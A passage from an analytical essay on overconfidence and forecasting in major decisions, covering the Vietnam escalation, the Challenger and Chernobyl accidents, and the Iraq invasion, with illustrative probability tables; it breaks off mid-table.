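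Johnson himself had doubts. At a conference on Guam in March 1967 he spoke of turning points, but afterward he reportedly described the war as an agonizing problem "that we do not have an answer for". He also had access to less optimistic views, because Richard Helms, the new director of the CIA, passed him what the agency later called "remarkably frank reports" from its officers.

The commanders had more reason to believe good news because their organizations rewarded it. The Air Force could measure bomb damage accurately from photographs, but it gave more weight to pilots' reports, which exaggerated the damage and counted some of it twice. A colonel who told his general that a raid had failed could hurt his career, and the Air Force competed with the Navy for money and missions. In these conditions, some officers will lie and others will come to believe the inflated figures.

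The gap between public and private statements predated Johnson's presidency. On 17 June 1952 Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, privately called it "futile and a mistake" to defend Indochina in Indochina. The next day he said publicly that the tide was "moving in our favor". In July 1965 Johnson told the public that he was sending more troops and that others would follow, but when a reporter asked whether this meant a change of policy, he said it did not. Gelb and Betts think critics have exaggerated the gap, because most official statements also warned of a long war. But officials stressed the good news to keep up morale and public support.

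The optimism of 1967 came too late to cause the main escalation. It probably made the government more willing to bear the war's casualties and expense, as Ellsberg's fourth step predicts. It also made Tet more shocking, and so may have helped stop further escalation.

### Would a better forecast have changed the decisions of 1965?

A president who thinks defeat would be terrible may fight at very poor odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Johnson would suffer a loss of 100 by withdrawing in 1965. If he fights, he loses 30 in lives, money and public support, plus 100 from a later defeat if the war fails. At a 50% chance of success, his expected loss from fighting is 30 + 0.5 × 100 = 80, so he fights. At 20% it is 110, so he withdraws. In the other rows, he has different beliefs about the war and about defeat.

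| What the president believes | Cost of withdrawing now | Fighting, 50% chance | Fighting, 20% chance | Fighting, no chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War costs 30, later defeat costs 100 | 100 | 80 | 110 | 130 |
| War costs 30, later defeat costs only 60, because it comes after the election | 100 | 60 | 78 | 90 |
| War costs 80, later defeat costs 60 | 100 | 110 | 128 | 140 |
| War costs 30, and defeat is half as bad, now or later | 50 | 45 | 54 | 60 |

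In the second row, which is closest to Ellsberg's machine, the president fights even if he is certain to lose. A more accurate forecast of his chance of winning does not change his decision, but a more accurate forecast of the war's cost does, as the third row shows.

Telling Johnson that his chance of winning was lower than McNamara thought would therefore probably not have stopped him in July 1965. He already had serious doubts, and Ball had given him the argument for leaving. A realistic account of the war's burden might have had more effect. Johnson limited that burden where he could, and he refused when McNamara wanted him to raise taxes to pay for the escalation and call up the reserves to man it. The plan he approved in July meant sending just under 194,000 Americans. McNaughton had considered more than twice as many, so a much larger war was foreseeable, but according to Gelb and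 Betts very few people imagined what Vietnam would be like by 1968.

The belief that withdrawal would be a disaster most needed testing. In early 1965 McNaughton listed American aims and gave 70% of the weight to avoiding a humiliating defeat, according to Time. Johnson later wrote, in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, that he had been convinced a retreat would open the path to a third world war. Ball thought the damage to American prestige would be brief. In June 1964 the CIA's Board of National Estimates, chaired by Sherman Kent, had also questioned the "domino theory" that one communist victory would quickly lead to others. It judged that if South Vietnam and Laos fell, probably no other country in the region would quickly follow, except perhaps Cambodia.

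Johnson and his advisers were too sure that an American retreat would lead to the worst, as Moltke had been too sure of the worst in 1914. Their fear had some basis, because nobody could be certain how the Soviet Union and China would respond to a retreat, and Johnson's domestic enemies would have blamed him for it. But they made little effort to find out whether the countries they thought they were protecting shared the fear. In 1967 Johnson sent Clark Clifford, an adviser who supported the war, to ask those countries for more troops. Their governments were so much less worried about South Vietnam than Clifford had expected that he began to turn against the war. The next year, as defense secretary, he urged Johnson to wind it down.

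## The Challenger and Chernobyl accidents, 1986

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch from Florida, killing all seven people aboard. On 26 April a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Officials in both countries had earlier put a number on the risk of disaster, which few of the leaders who went to war in 1914 or 1941 had done. The shuttle flew 135 times in all, so one can compare NASA's number with what happened.

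Two solid-fuel booster rockets helped lift the shuttle. Each was a stack of steel sections. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each of the "field joints", which workers assembled at the launch site. On Challenger, hot gas leaked through a field joint in the right-hand booster. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to find out why.

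### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. It actually lost two in 135 flights, Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia in 2003.

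| | If the risk is 1 in 100,000 | If the risk is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses in 135 flights | 0.00135 | 1.35 |
| Chance of at least one loss in the first 25 flights | 1 in 4,000 | 22% |
| Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights | About 1 in 1.1 million | 39% |

Exactly two losses in 135 flights are about 260,000 times more likely if the engineers' estimate was right than if the managers' was. Someone who had initially thought the managers 1,000 times more likely to be right should therefore end up favouring the engineers by about 260 to 1. There were too few flights to show that the engineers were exactly right, since two losses are consistent with any risk between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19 per flight. These calculations treat every flight as equally risky, although NASA redesigned the joints after Challenger, but no reasonable adjustment would make the managers' estimate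 plausible.

The managers also had good evidence against their figure before the accident. A safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Many were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Since the shuttle used two boosters, even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have meant losing a shuttle about every 500 flights from this cause alone. The 24 safe flights before Challenger were weak evidence for the managers' figure, because a shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk per flight would complete 24 flights safely 79% of the time.

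The engineers also disagreed among themselves about the risk that the shuttle's main engines would fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put it at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000.

It is unclear whether the managers believed their number. NASA argued in a February 1985 document that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He thought managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure funding, or might have believed in it because they were out of touch with their engineers. Earlier, during the Apollo programme, NASA managers had stopped estimating the risk of a fatal accident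 because they feared how the public would react to the alarming results.

NASA's choice of passengers suggests that its managers thought the shuttle was fairly safe. They put a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, on Challenger, and had flown a senator and a congressman in the previous ten months. Managers who privately put the risk at 1 in 100 would have had strong reasons not to fly them. But they could have thought the shuttle safe enough for these passengers without believing the risk was as low as 1 in 100,000.

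### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. In the coldest earlier launch, a year before, the joints were at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas got past the primary O-rings in two field joints and blackened the grease behind them. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, feared that a colder launch would be worse.

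When a booster ignites, the pressure bends its joints and opens a gap, which the rings must fill within a fraction of a second. Cold makes rubber stiffer. Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In Thiokol's 1985 tests, engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, the ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F and lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

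That evening Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns by telephone to NASA managers at Marshall and at the launch site. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* includes the participants' testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for Marshall, disputed his reasoning. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

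Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again with photographs and a sketch, then gave up when nobody seemed to listen. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that a primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the backup ring would hold if the primary failed.

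Nobody that night gave a probability that the joint would fail. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, he said he couldn't. Lund later testified that he and his colleagues had slipped into looking for proof that the booster would fail, and "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Earlier reviews had always required them to show that it was safe to fly. When Thiokol's managers came back on the line, they called the temperature data inconclusive and treated the lack of proof as a reason to go ahead. This was overprecision, because the less they knew about how the rings behaved in such cold, the wider the range of outcomes they should have considered.

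Mulloy had some grounds for questioning the advice. A ring had sealed at 30°F in two tests, although not in a real joint. The shuttle had flown 24 times without any temperature limit for the joints, and Thiokol was proposing one the night before a launch. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol had also told NASA that the next flight might show the same damage and that this was acceptable. These were reasons to ask for better evidence, but they did not justify confidence that the joint would seal at 31°F, its estimated temperature when Challenger took off.

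### The flights without damage

During the call, someone pointed out that a shuttle launched at 75°F in October 1985 had also come back with soot behind its O-rings. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight was blacker and covered more of the joint. The warm flight showed that damage could occur without cold, but some managers took it as evidence that temperature made no difference.

A graph that played an important part in the discussion seemed to support them. It showed the seven flights on which heat had damaged O-rings in the field joints, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest flight had the most damage, but the warmest had the second most, and the graph showed no visible trend. Cherry explains in *Challenger* that whoever prepared the graph had left out the flights without damage, thinking these contributed no information about temperature.

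This was a mistake. A list of damaged flights can show how cold those flights were, but not how often cold flights suffer damage. For that, one also needs to know how many flights at each temperature came back unharmed. The Rogers Commission's table of past launches gives the answer:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

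(The Rogers Commission itself counted 20 warmer flights, but one of them lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect the rings.)

If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. This slightly overstates the evidence, because one chooses the cutoff between cold and warm after seeing the data. A change in leak testing might also have caused the damage. From February 1984 technicians tested the field joints with air at higher pressure, which blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. All four cold flights came after that change, but so did 11 warmer flights, and only two of those had damage. The change therefore does not explain why damage was more common on the cold flights.

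In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the 23 flights with usable data. They fitted a curve giving the chance of damage at each temperature, then estimated how likely the damage was to become catastrophic. They estimated that a catastrophic field-joint failure had at least a 13% chance of happening at 31°F. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced that chance to about 2%.

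The 13% is very uncertain because no shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls the step down to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation". But Thiokol and NASA had the data to see, without advanced statistics, that all four of the coldest flights had suffered damage.

### How damage came to seem normal

The Rogers Commission blamed poor communication and management, above all at Marshall. Its view has dominated discussion of the accident, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the centre. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded instead that managers and engineers had gradually come to accept damage that the original design did not allow for, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". She had at first suspected that managers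 knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule, but she found that they had mostly followed the rules.

The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. When more rings burned in early 1984, Thiokol calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA accepted the erosion and kept flying. In April 1985 a ring in another type of joint, in the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring also burned, but it held.

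Mulloy responded by placing a formal constraint on future launches, then waived it for each of the six flights before the accident. He blamed the failure on a weak leak test that had missed a bad seal, and ordered a stronger test for the nozzle joints. He may have been right about the cause, but the calculation of 0.090 inches was based on the assumption that the primary ring would seal, and a primary ring had now failed to do so.

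Managers were also reassured that the damaged rings had burned only a third of the way to their centre, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The engineers had not designed the beam to crack, so the crack shows that the design has failed, and the uncracked part is not a safety factor.

A safe flight with a damaged ring is only weak evidence that such damage is tolerable. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that field-joint damage destroys the shuttle on one in 10 flights with such damage or on one in 1,000. After seven such flights return safely, the engineer should still think there is about a one-in-three chance that the risk is one in 10. The risk on the next damaged flight would then be about 3%, down from 5% initially.

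Vaughan explains how a group can become overconfident without anyone in it being vain or reckless. Each decision relied on the last, and the managers ended up more confident in the joints than the evidence warranted. This is still overconfidence, so her theory mainly conflicts with explanations that blame arrogant or dishonest individuals.

However, people can also get used to a danger without underestimating it, as some of Thiokol's engineers seem to have done. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote that if a field joint had the same problem as the nozzle joint, it would be a "jump ball" (it could go either way) whether the joint held, and that people could die. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" and later told colleagues that the company should stop shipping boosters. Yet Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly in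 normal weather.

### Pressure to launch

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make space flight routine and cheap, which required frequent flights. According to the Rogers Commission's *Pressures on the System*, NASA first planned one flight a week and later aimed for 24 a year by 1990. It managed nine in 1985, and even those strained its staff and supplies of spare parts. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that the schedule "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations" and that Congress and the administration shared the blame for the pressure on NASA.

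Thiokol also had reason to fear losing its contract. In July 1985 Boisjoly had warned that NASA might give the work to a competitor if the company did not fix the joints. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to please a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on his thinking.

Pressure alone probably does not explain the launch, since that would mean the managers knew the danger was serious and went ahead anyway. NASA had called off a launch the day before because of crosswinds, and on 27 January Thiokol at first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Managers who had postponed a launch for wind would probably have postponed this one if they had believed it had a 13% chance of disaster.

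Suppose that losing a shuttle and its crew is as bad as 1,000 days of delay (an invented figure). The statisticians estimated that waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk by 11 percentage points, which would justify a delay of up to 110 days. If the total risk was 1 in 100,000, eliminating it would justify a delay of only 14 minutes. A better estimate of the risk would therefore very probably have changed the decision to launch that morning. That is harder to say of the American decision to fight in Vietnam.

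Schedule pressure did more harm in the years before the accident. Grounding the shuttle until Thiokol had redesigned the joints would have meant a long delay, and NASA chose to keep flying while it worked on a 27-month repair programme. Pressure and overconfidence probably strengthened each other, because managers who had promised more flights had a motive to believe that the joints were safe. NASA had also overestimated what it could do when it promised 24 flights a year.

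The House Committee on Science and Technology disagreed with the Rogers Commission that the main cause was poor communication. It thought the fundamental problem was years of bad technical decisions by people who had the necessary information. The committee's view fits the decision to keep flying after August 1985, when NASA's headquarters received a detailed briefing on the O-rings and nobody suggested grounding the fleet. The Commission's view fits the decision to launch Challenger, because Mulloy and his superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, never told the officials in charge of the launch about Thiokol's objections. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F recommendation.

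### Chernobyl

Plous notes that two months before the Chernobyl accident, Ukraine's minister of power, Vitali Sklyarov, put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years". The claim appeared in *Soviet Life*, a magazine that the Soviet government published for American readers, so it is poor evidence of what he privately believed. The 15 or so Soviet reactors of Chernobyl's type had run for fewer than 100 reactor-years in total when the accident happened. If he meant 10,000 years of running a single reactor, the chance of a meltdown in that time was less than 1% at his odds.

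On the night of the Chernobyl accident, operators were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. The reactor's power fell far below the planned level, and to raise it they pulled out most of the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction. This made two design flaws dangerous. When the cooling water turned to steam, the reaction sped up and produced more steam. The control rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends, and as fully withdrawn rods re-entered the reactor, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. The operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and seconds later the reactor exploded.

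The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, first reported on the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Its report, INSAG-1, relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna, and put most of the blame on the operators for breaking rules. In 1992 the group used new information from Soviet investigators to revise this account in INSAG-7, which gave much more weight to the design of the reactor and its control rods. INSAG-7 also found that some of the alleged violations had not been violations. For example, the Soviet experts had said that the rules forbade running the reactor for long at such low power, but no such rule existed.

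Engineers had seen the effect of the control rods in 1983, while testing a new reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The reactor's designers knew of the result but did not correct the fault before the accident. According to INSAG-7, many people apparently thought the conditions in which the fault would matter would never occur. They were too sure of this, much as NASA's managers were too sure that a burned O-ring would still seal.

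The operators are harder to accuse of overconfidence. Because of Soviet secrecy about reactor problems, they did not know that the shutdown button could make the reaction surge, and they had every reason to expect the opposite. INSAG-7 still criticized them for continuing the test after the power had fallen so far below the planned level. But the operators would have had a much stronger reason to stop if the designers had explained the danger to them in 1983.

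## The invasion of Iraq, 2003

On 20 March 2003 the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq to overthrow its dictator, Saddam Hussein. President George W. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that Saddam had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones, in defiance of the United Nations. The invaders defeated the Iraqi army in about three weeks. They found none of the expected weapons stockpiles, and an insurgency began almost at once. According to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016), the war had killed 179 British troops, almost 4,500 Americans and more than 100,000 Iraqis by the time British combat forces left in 2009.

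Largely the same officials judged that Iraq had banned weapons, that its army would fall quickly, and that order would return with few foreign troops. They were right about the quick victory and wrong about the other two, so a general tendency to overconfidence cannot fully explain their errors. People who blame overconfidence for the invasion often treat the three judgements as one.

### The quick victory

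In September 2002 Bush asked General Tommy Franks whether the United States could win. Franks, who ran American military operations in the Middle East as head of Central Command, answered "Absolutely." *Top Secret Polo Step* (Battle and Blanton, 2007) includes the exchange in a chronology of the war planning. Franks had good grounds for his answer, because an American-led coalition had routed the Iraqi army in 1991 and years of sanctions had weakened it since.

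In a study for the US Army, the research institute RAND found that the planners questioned virtually all their assumptions about combat from several angles but never seriously challenged their assumptions about what would follow. They still got some details of the campaign wrong. They assumed that Iraqi troops would stay in their garrisons, and soon after the invasion began an unnamed official admitted to reporters that the administration had underestimated Iraqi resistance.

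### The weapons estimate

In September 2002, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the American intelligence agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint statement of their views, on Iraq's weapons. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies had never written one devoted to that subject. They finished the estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), within weeks and attached a level of confidence to its main judgements. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons.

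| Confidence | What the agencies judged | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| High | Iraq is continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and expanding some of them | Right only about missiles |
| High | Iraq has chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles | Right only about missiles |
| High | The agencies are failing to detect parts of these programmes | There was little to detect |
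| High | Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within a year of obtaining the material for one | Untested |
| Moderate | Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Iraq had none, and was not trying to build one |
| Low | When Saddam would use his weapons, and whether he would attack the United States or help al-Qaeda do so | He had none to use |

The agencies did not say what percentage "high confidence" meant, so nobody can score these judgements exactly. Most of the failures also followed from a single belief, that Saddam was hiding programmes he had in fact abandoned, so they are much weaker evidence of poor calibration than several unrelated failures would be.

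Some agencies dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Air Force doubted that Iraq had designed its drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. But the dissenters did not challenge the judgement that Iraq had such agents.

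Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to explain the failure. The WMD Commission wrote in its letter to the president that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. In its *Case Study*, however, it accepted that the analysts had started from a reasonable hypothesis. Saddam had used chemical weapons before, had obstructed inspectors and had never accounted for all his old stocks. In 1990 the agencies had thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer.

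The commissioners complained that this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons, much as Thiokol's managers had looked for proof that their booster would fail. For example, most agencies thought Iraq wanted some high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When the Iraqis said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts treated this as a cover story. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the Iraqis had probably been telling the truth.

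Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from a single source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Serious doubts about him arose before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003. Nobody told Powell about these doubts, even though he was trying to remove questionable claims from his speech.

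### A plausible conclusion held too firmly

Jervis, who studied the failure in a 2010 book, thought the agencies' conclusion was more plausible than any alternative. According to *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, the Hudson Institute's review of the book, he thought they were wrong to be so certain. He doubted that harder questioning would have changed the conclusion much. The WMD Commission, however, thought the agencies could have come much closer to the truth, and criticized them for hiding how thin their evidence was. A well-calibrated estimate would probably still have said that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, while making clear that this was largely an inference from Saddam's past behaviour.

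Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, led Britain's Iraq Inquiry from 2009 to 2016. According to a press report copied by News Sniffer, the inquiry found that British intelligence officials and policymakers had never examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction or programmes to develop them. This was overprecision, because they left the true answer out of the range they considered.

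United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, which gave the intelligence agencies a chance to correct themselves. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, and thinks a search would miss them half the time. If a search finds nothing, the analyst should then be 82% sure. After five independent searches that find nothing, the analyst should be only 22% sure. An analyst who thinks the Iraqis hide weapons so well that a search would miss them 90% of the time should drop only to 89% after the first search. Finding nothing should not make either analyst more confident that the weapons exist, because inspectors are at least as likely to find nothing if there are no weapons.

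In *The mother of all post-mortems*, Jervis (2017) is puzzled that neither the British nor the American agencies reconsidered in the last month before the war, when Saddam finally cooperated and the inspectors still found no weapons programmes. He suspects that American intelligence officers had realized war was coming whatever they wrote and had stopped working seriously on the question.

He also warns that hindsight shapes all such criticism. If the invaders had found the weapons, he argues, few people would have cared that the agencies had been too certain. Judging the agencies that way is outcome bias, but whether they were overprecise does not depend on the outcome. The match between the tubes and the rockets, for instance, was as good a reason for doubt before the invasion as after it.

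### Planning for the occupation

The forecasts for the occupation were less defensible than the weapons estimate. In August 2002, Central Command's planners showed Bush and his advisers top-secret slides that gave the length of the post-war phase as "months". One slide, described in Gulf News' *US planned 2006 Iraq exit*, showed the American force falling from 270,000 to 5,000 within 45 months of the invasion, by December 2006. Salon's *The Pentagon plan for Iraq* (2007) puts the actual number that month at about 140,000.

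Other people inside the government expected to need many more troops:

| Who made the forecast | When | Troops needed after the fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Players in a Central Command war game | 1999 | 400,000, and still a great deal of disorder |
| Central Command's planners | August 2002 | 5,000 by December 2006 |
| General Eric Shinseki, head of the US Army | February 2003 | Several hundred thousand |
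| Pentagon officials | February 2003 | About 100,000 Americans, plus tens of thousands of allies |
| General Franks | Before the invasion | A peak of 250,000, then fewer |
| Senior administration officials | Before the invasion | 30,000 to 40,000 by the autumn of 2003 |

Shinseki gave his estimate on 25 February 2003, when a senator asked him for one. He explained that Iraq was a large country with ethnic tensions (Giggenheim, 2003, *Occupying force in Iraq could be in hundreds of thousands*). Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told another committee that the estimate was "wildly off the mark". He found it hard to conceive that keeping order would take more troops than winning the war. Wolfowitz also argued that Iraq had no history of ethnic strife like Bosnia's, and that Iraqis would welcome the Americans (Schmitt, 2003, *Pentagon Contradicts General on Iraq Occupation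 Force's Size*). The first argument was weak, since Saddam had crushed large Kurdish and Shia revolts only twelve years earlier.

Wolfowitz was much less certain about the cost. Newspapers had reported that Pentagon specialists expected war and reconstruction to cost $60 billion to $95 billion that fiscal year. He thought the upper figure was too high, but added that the scenarios ran from $10 billion to $100 billion and that "we have no idea what we will need". If he did not know what the war would require, he had no good basis for ruling out Shinseki's number. In June a congressman said that operations in Iraq were costing $3 billion a month, according to Government Executive's *Defense official rejects call for more troops in Iraq, Afghanistan* (2003). At that rate, 45 months of operations would cost $135 billion, even if the fighting did not increase.

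The administration had received other warnings. In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint assessments, wrote that building a stable democracy in Iraq would be "a long, difficult and probably turbulent challenge" (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Report Comes Out On "Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Postwar Iraq"*, 2007). The Washington Times (2007) reports that the council's two papers went to scores of officials. Bush later replied that he had been warned about many things, "some of which happened, some of which didn't happen".

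He had a point, since American planners prepared in detail for more than a million refugees, widespread hunger and burning oil fields, and none of these problems arose on the expected scale. But the preparations also show that the planners could take a bad outcome seriously. They did not do the same for a breakdown of order, although they had been warned of that too.

RAND describes how people who tried to plan for disorder got little support. The Defense Department mostly ignored the State Department's large study, the Future of Iraq project, and kept its leader, Tom Warrick, from joining the office that was to run post-war reconstruction. That office opened only eight weeks before the war. At a planning meeting in February, its staff asked who would keep order after the fighting and got no clear answer. In December 2002, observers at a Central Command exercise had noticed that the war plans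 included little about the aftermath. The military created a task force to fill the gap, but put it under a one-star general whom the main planners outranked, and disbanded it by the end of March.

Franks thought civilians should handle the aftermath. He recalled telling officials in Washington to deal with "the day after" while he dealt with the war. The civilians assumed that the Iraqi police and army would keep order. When Baghdad fell, the police and army disappeared, looters wrecked buildings that American bombers had carefully spared, and American troops had no orders to stop the looting.

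RAND considers the optimistic assumptions as reasonable as various gloomier ones, and blames officials for failing to plan for anything else. Its view of the assumptions seems slightly generous, given how many specialists had foreseen trouble. But even a planner who found them likely should have kept more troops available in case they proved wrong. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, and Franks stopped sending reinforcements, including the 1st Cavalry Division, earlier than their own planners had intended. The German planners of 1941 had shown the same overprecision when they planned only for a quick Soviet collapse.

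More troops might not have been enough. RAND thinks an insurgency would have been much less able to take root if the Americans had imposed order immediately, but admits that nobody can prove this. Byman (2008), in *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle*, argues that the shortage of troops, the decision to disband the Iraqi army and other mistakes made existing structural problems much worse. The players in the 1999 war game had also found that 400,000 troops would not guarantee success. Better forecasts might therefore have helped more by discouraging the invasion than by improving the occupation.

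### The Chilcot findings

Blair told the Iraq Inquiry that nobody could have foreseen the occupation's difficulties. Chilcot replied, "We do not agree that hindsight is required." According to Forces News' *Chilcot report key findings*, he named internal strife and Iranian interference among the risks. The British government had assumed that it could quickly withdraw most of its troops and send very few civilians. The Institute for Government's *Chilcot report system under strain* quotes the inquiry's verdict that this planning was "wholly inadequate", even though the government had information indicating how large the task might be. Ministers and senior officials do not seem to have commissioned a systematic evaluation of the risks, according to Civil Service World's *Chilcot Iraq report*.

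Jervis's caution about hindsight mostly doesn't undermine these findings, because people wrote down their warnings before the invasion. But the findings don't show that Blair was confident about the occupation. Jervis notes that Blair's inner circle, and to some extent Blair himself, worried about the lack of post-war planning, and he wonders why Blair did not make British support conditional on a decent plan. Perhaps Blair could hardly threaten to stay out because he had already promised to stand by the Americans. If so, he went ahead despite his doubts, and a more realistic forecast of the occupation might not have stopped him.

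### Saddam Hussein's misjudgements

Saddam also misjudged his position, since uncertainty about his weapons gave the Americans a reason to invade. The Iraq Survey Group, which examined captured documents and questioned captured officials, concluded that he wanted others to remain unsure whether he had any, because the doubt helped him deter Iran and Israel and control Iraqis who might rebel. It found that only a handful of his closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy his weapons and stop work on new ones.

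According to Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Saddam thought that Russia or France might prevent an invasion. If they failed, he hoped to kill enough Americans to turn the American public against the war. Debs and Monteiro call this strategy risky but not irrational. Saddam still overestimated his army, which the Americans had already routed once. Many Americans did turn against the war as casualties rose, but by then he had lost power.

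A more realistic Saddam might have proved earlier that he had disarmed. The political scientist David Lake is puzzled that Saddam did not do so in the autumn of 2002, when the Americans clearly intended to attack. However, Jervis points out that the Americans and British never tried to assure him that he could keep power, or that they would lift at least some sanctions, if he gave up his weapons. Admitting that he had none would have exposed his weakness to Iran without necessarily saving him from invasion. His refusal to admit it until so late is therefore only moderate evidence that he underestimated the danger.

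### Fear, prevention and a decision already made

Bush asked Rumsfeld for a war plan in November 2001, ten weeks after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. Richard Haass, the State Department's head of policy planning, recalled telling Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, in early July 2002 that he had doubts about confronting Iraq. She told him not to waste his breath, because the decision had been made. The intelligence agencies finished their estimate of Iraq's weapons three months later, so it cannot have persuaded Bush to confront Iraq. An earlier belief that Iraq had the weapons may have persuaded him, since Central Command's slides of August 2002 already listed it as a planning assumption.

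The early decision may also have made officials more confident, as one theory predicts people become once they have made up their minds. RAND suggests that after Bush decided to invade, officials may have taken warnings about the occupation as attempts to obstruct him.

Jervis argues that the attacks of September 2001 made both governments less willing to tolerate unlikely but terrible dangers. Neither expected Saddam to give weapons to terrorists soon, but both feared that he might eventually. They knew that an invasion would increase the immediate danger. In the October estimate, the agencies thought that Saddam might turn to al-Qaeda only if he were desperate. Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, argued that the estimate therefore undermined the case for invading (*Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, Duck of Minerva, 2012).

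A government that fears a future threat this much may attack even if it doubts that the threat is real. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2016) notes that people inside the administration saw uncertainty about Iraq's weapons as itself a reason for war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an Iraqi nuclear weapon would do the United States 100 units of harm, and that an invasion would certainly prevent it. The decision then depends on how likely Iraq is to get the weapon without an invasion, and on how much harm the war would do.

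| Chance that Iraq gets a nuclear weapon | If the war costs 10 | If the war costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Invade, because 80 is more than 10 | Invade, because 80 is more than 60 |
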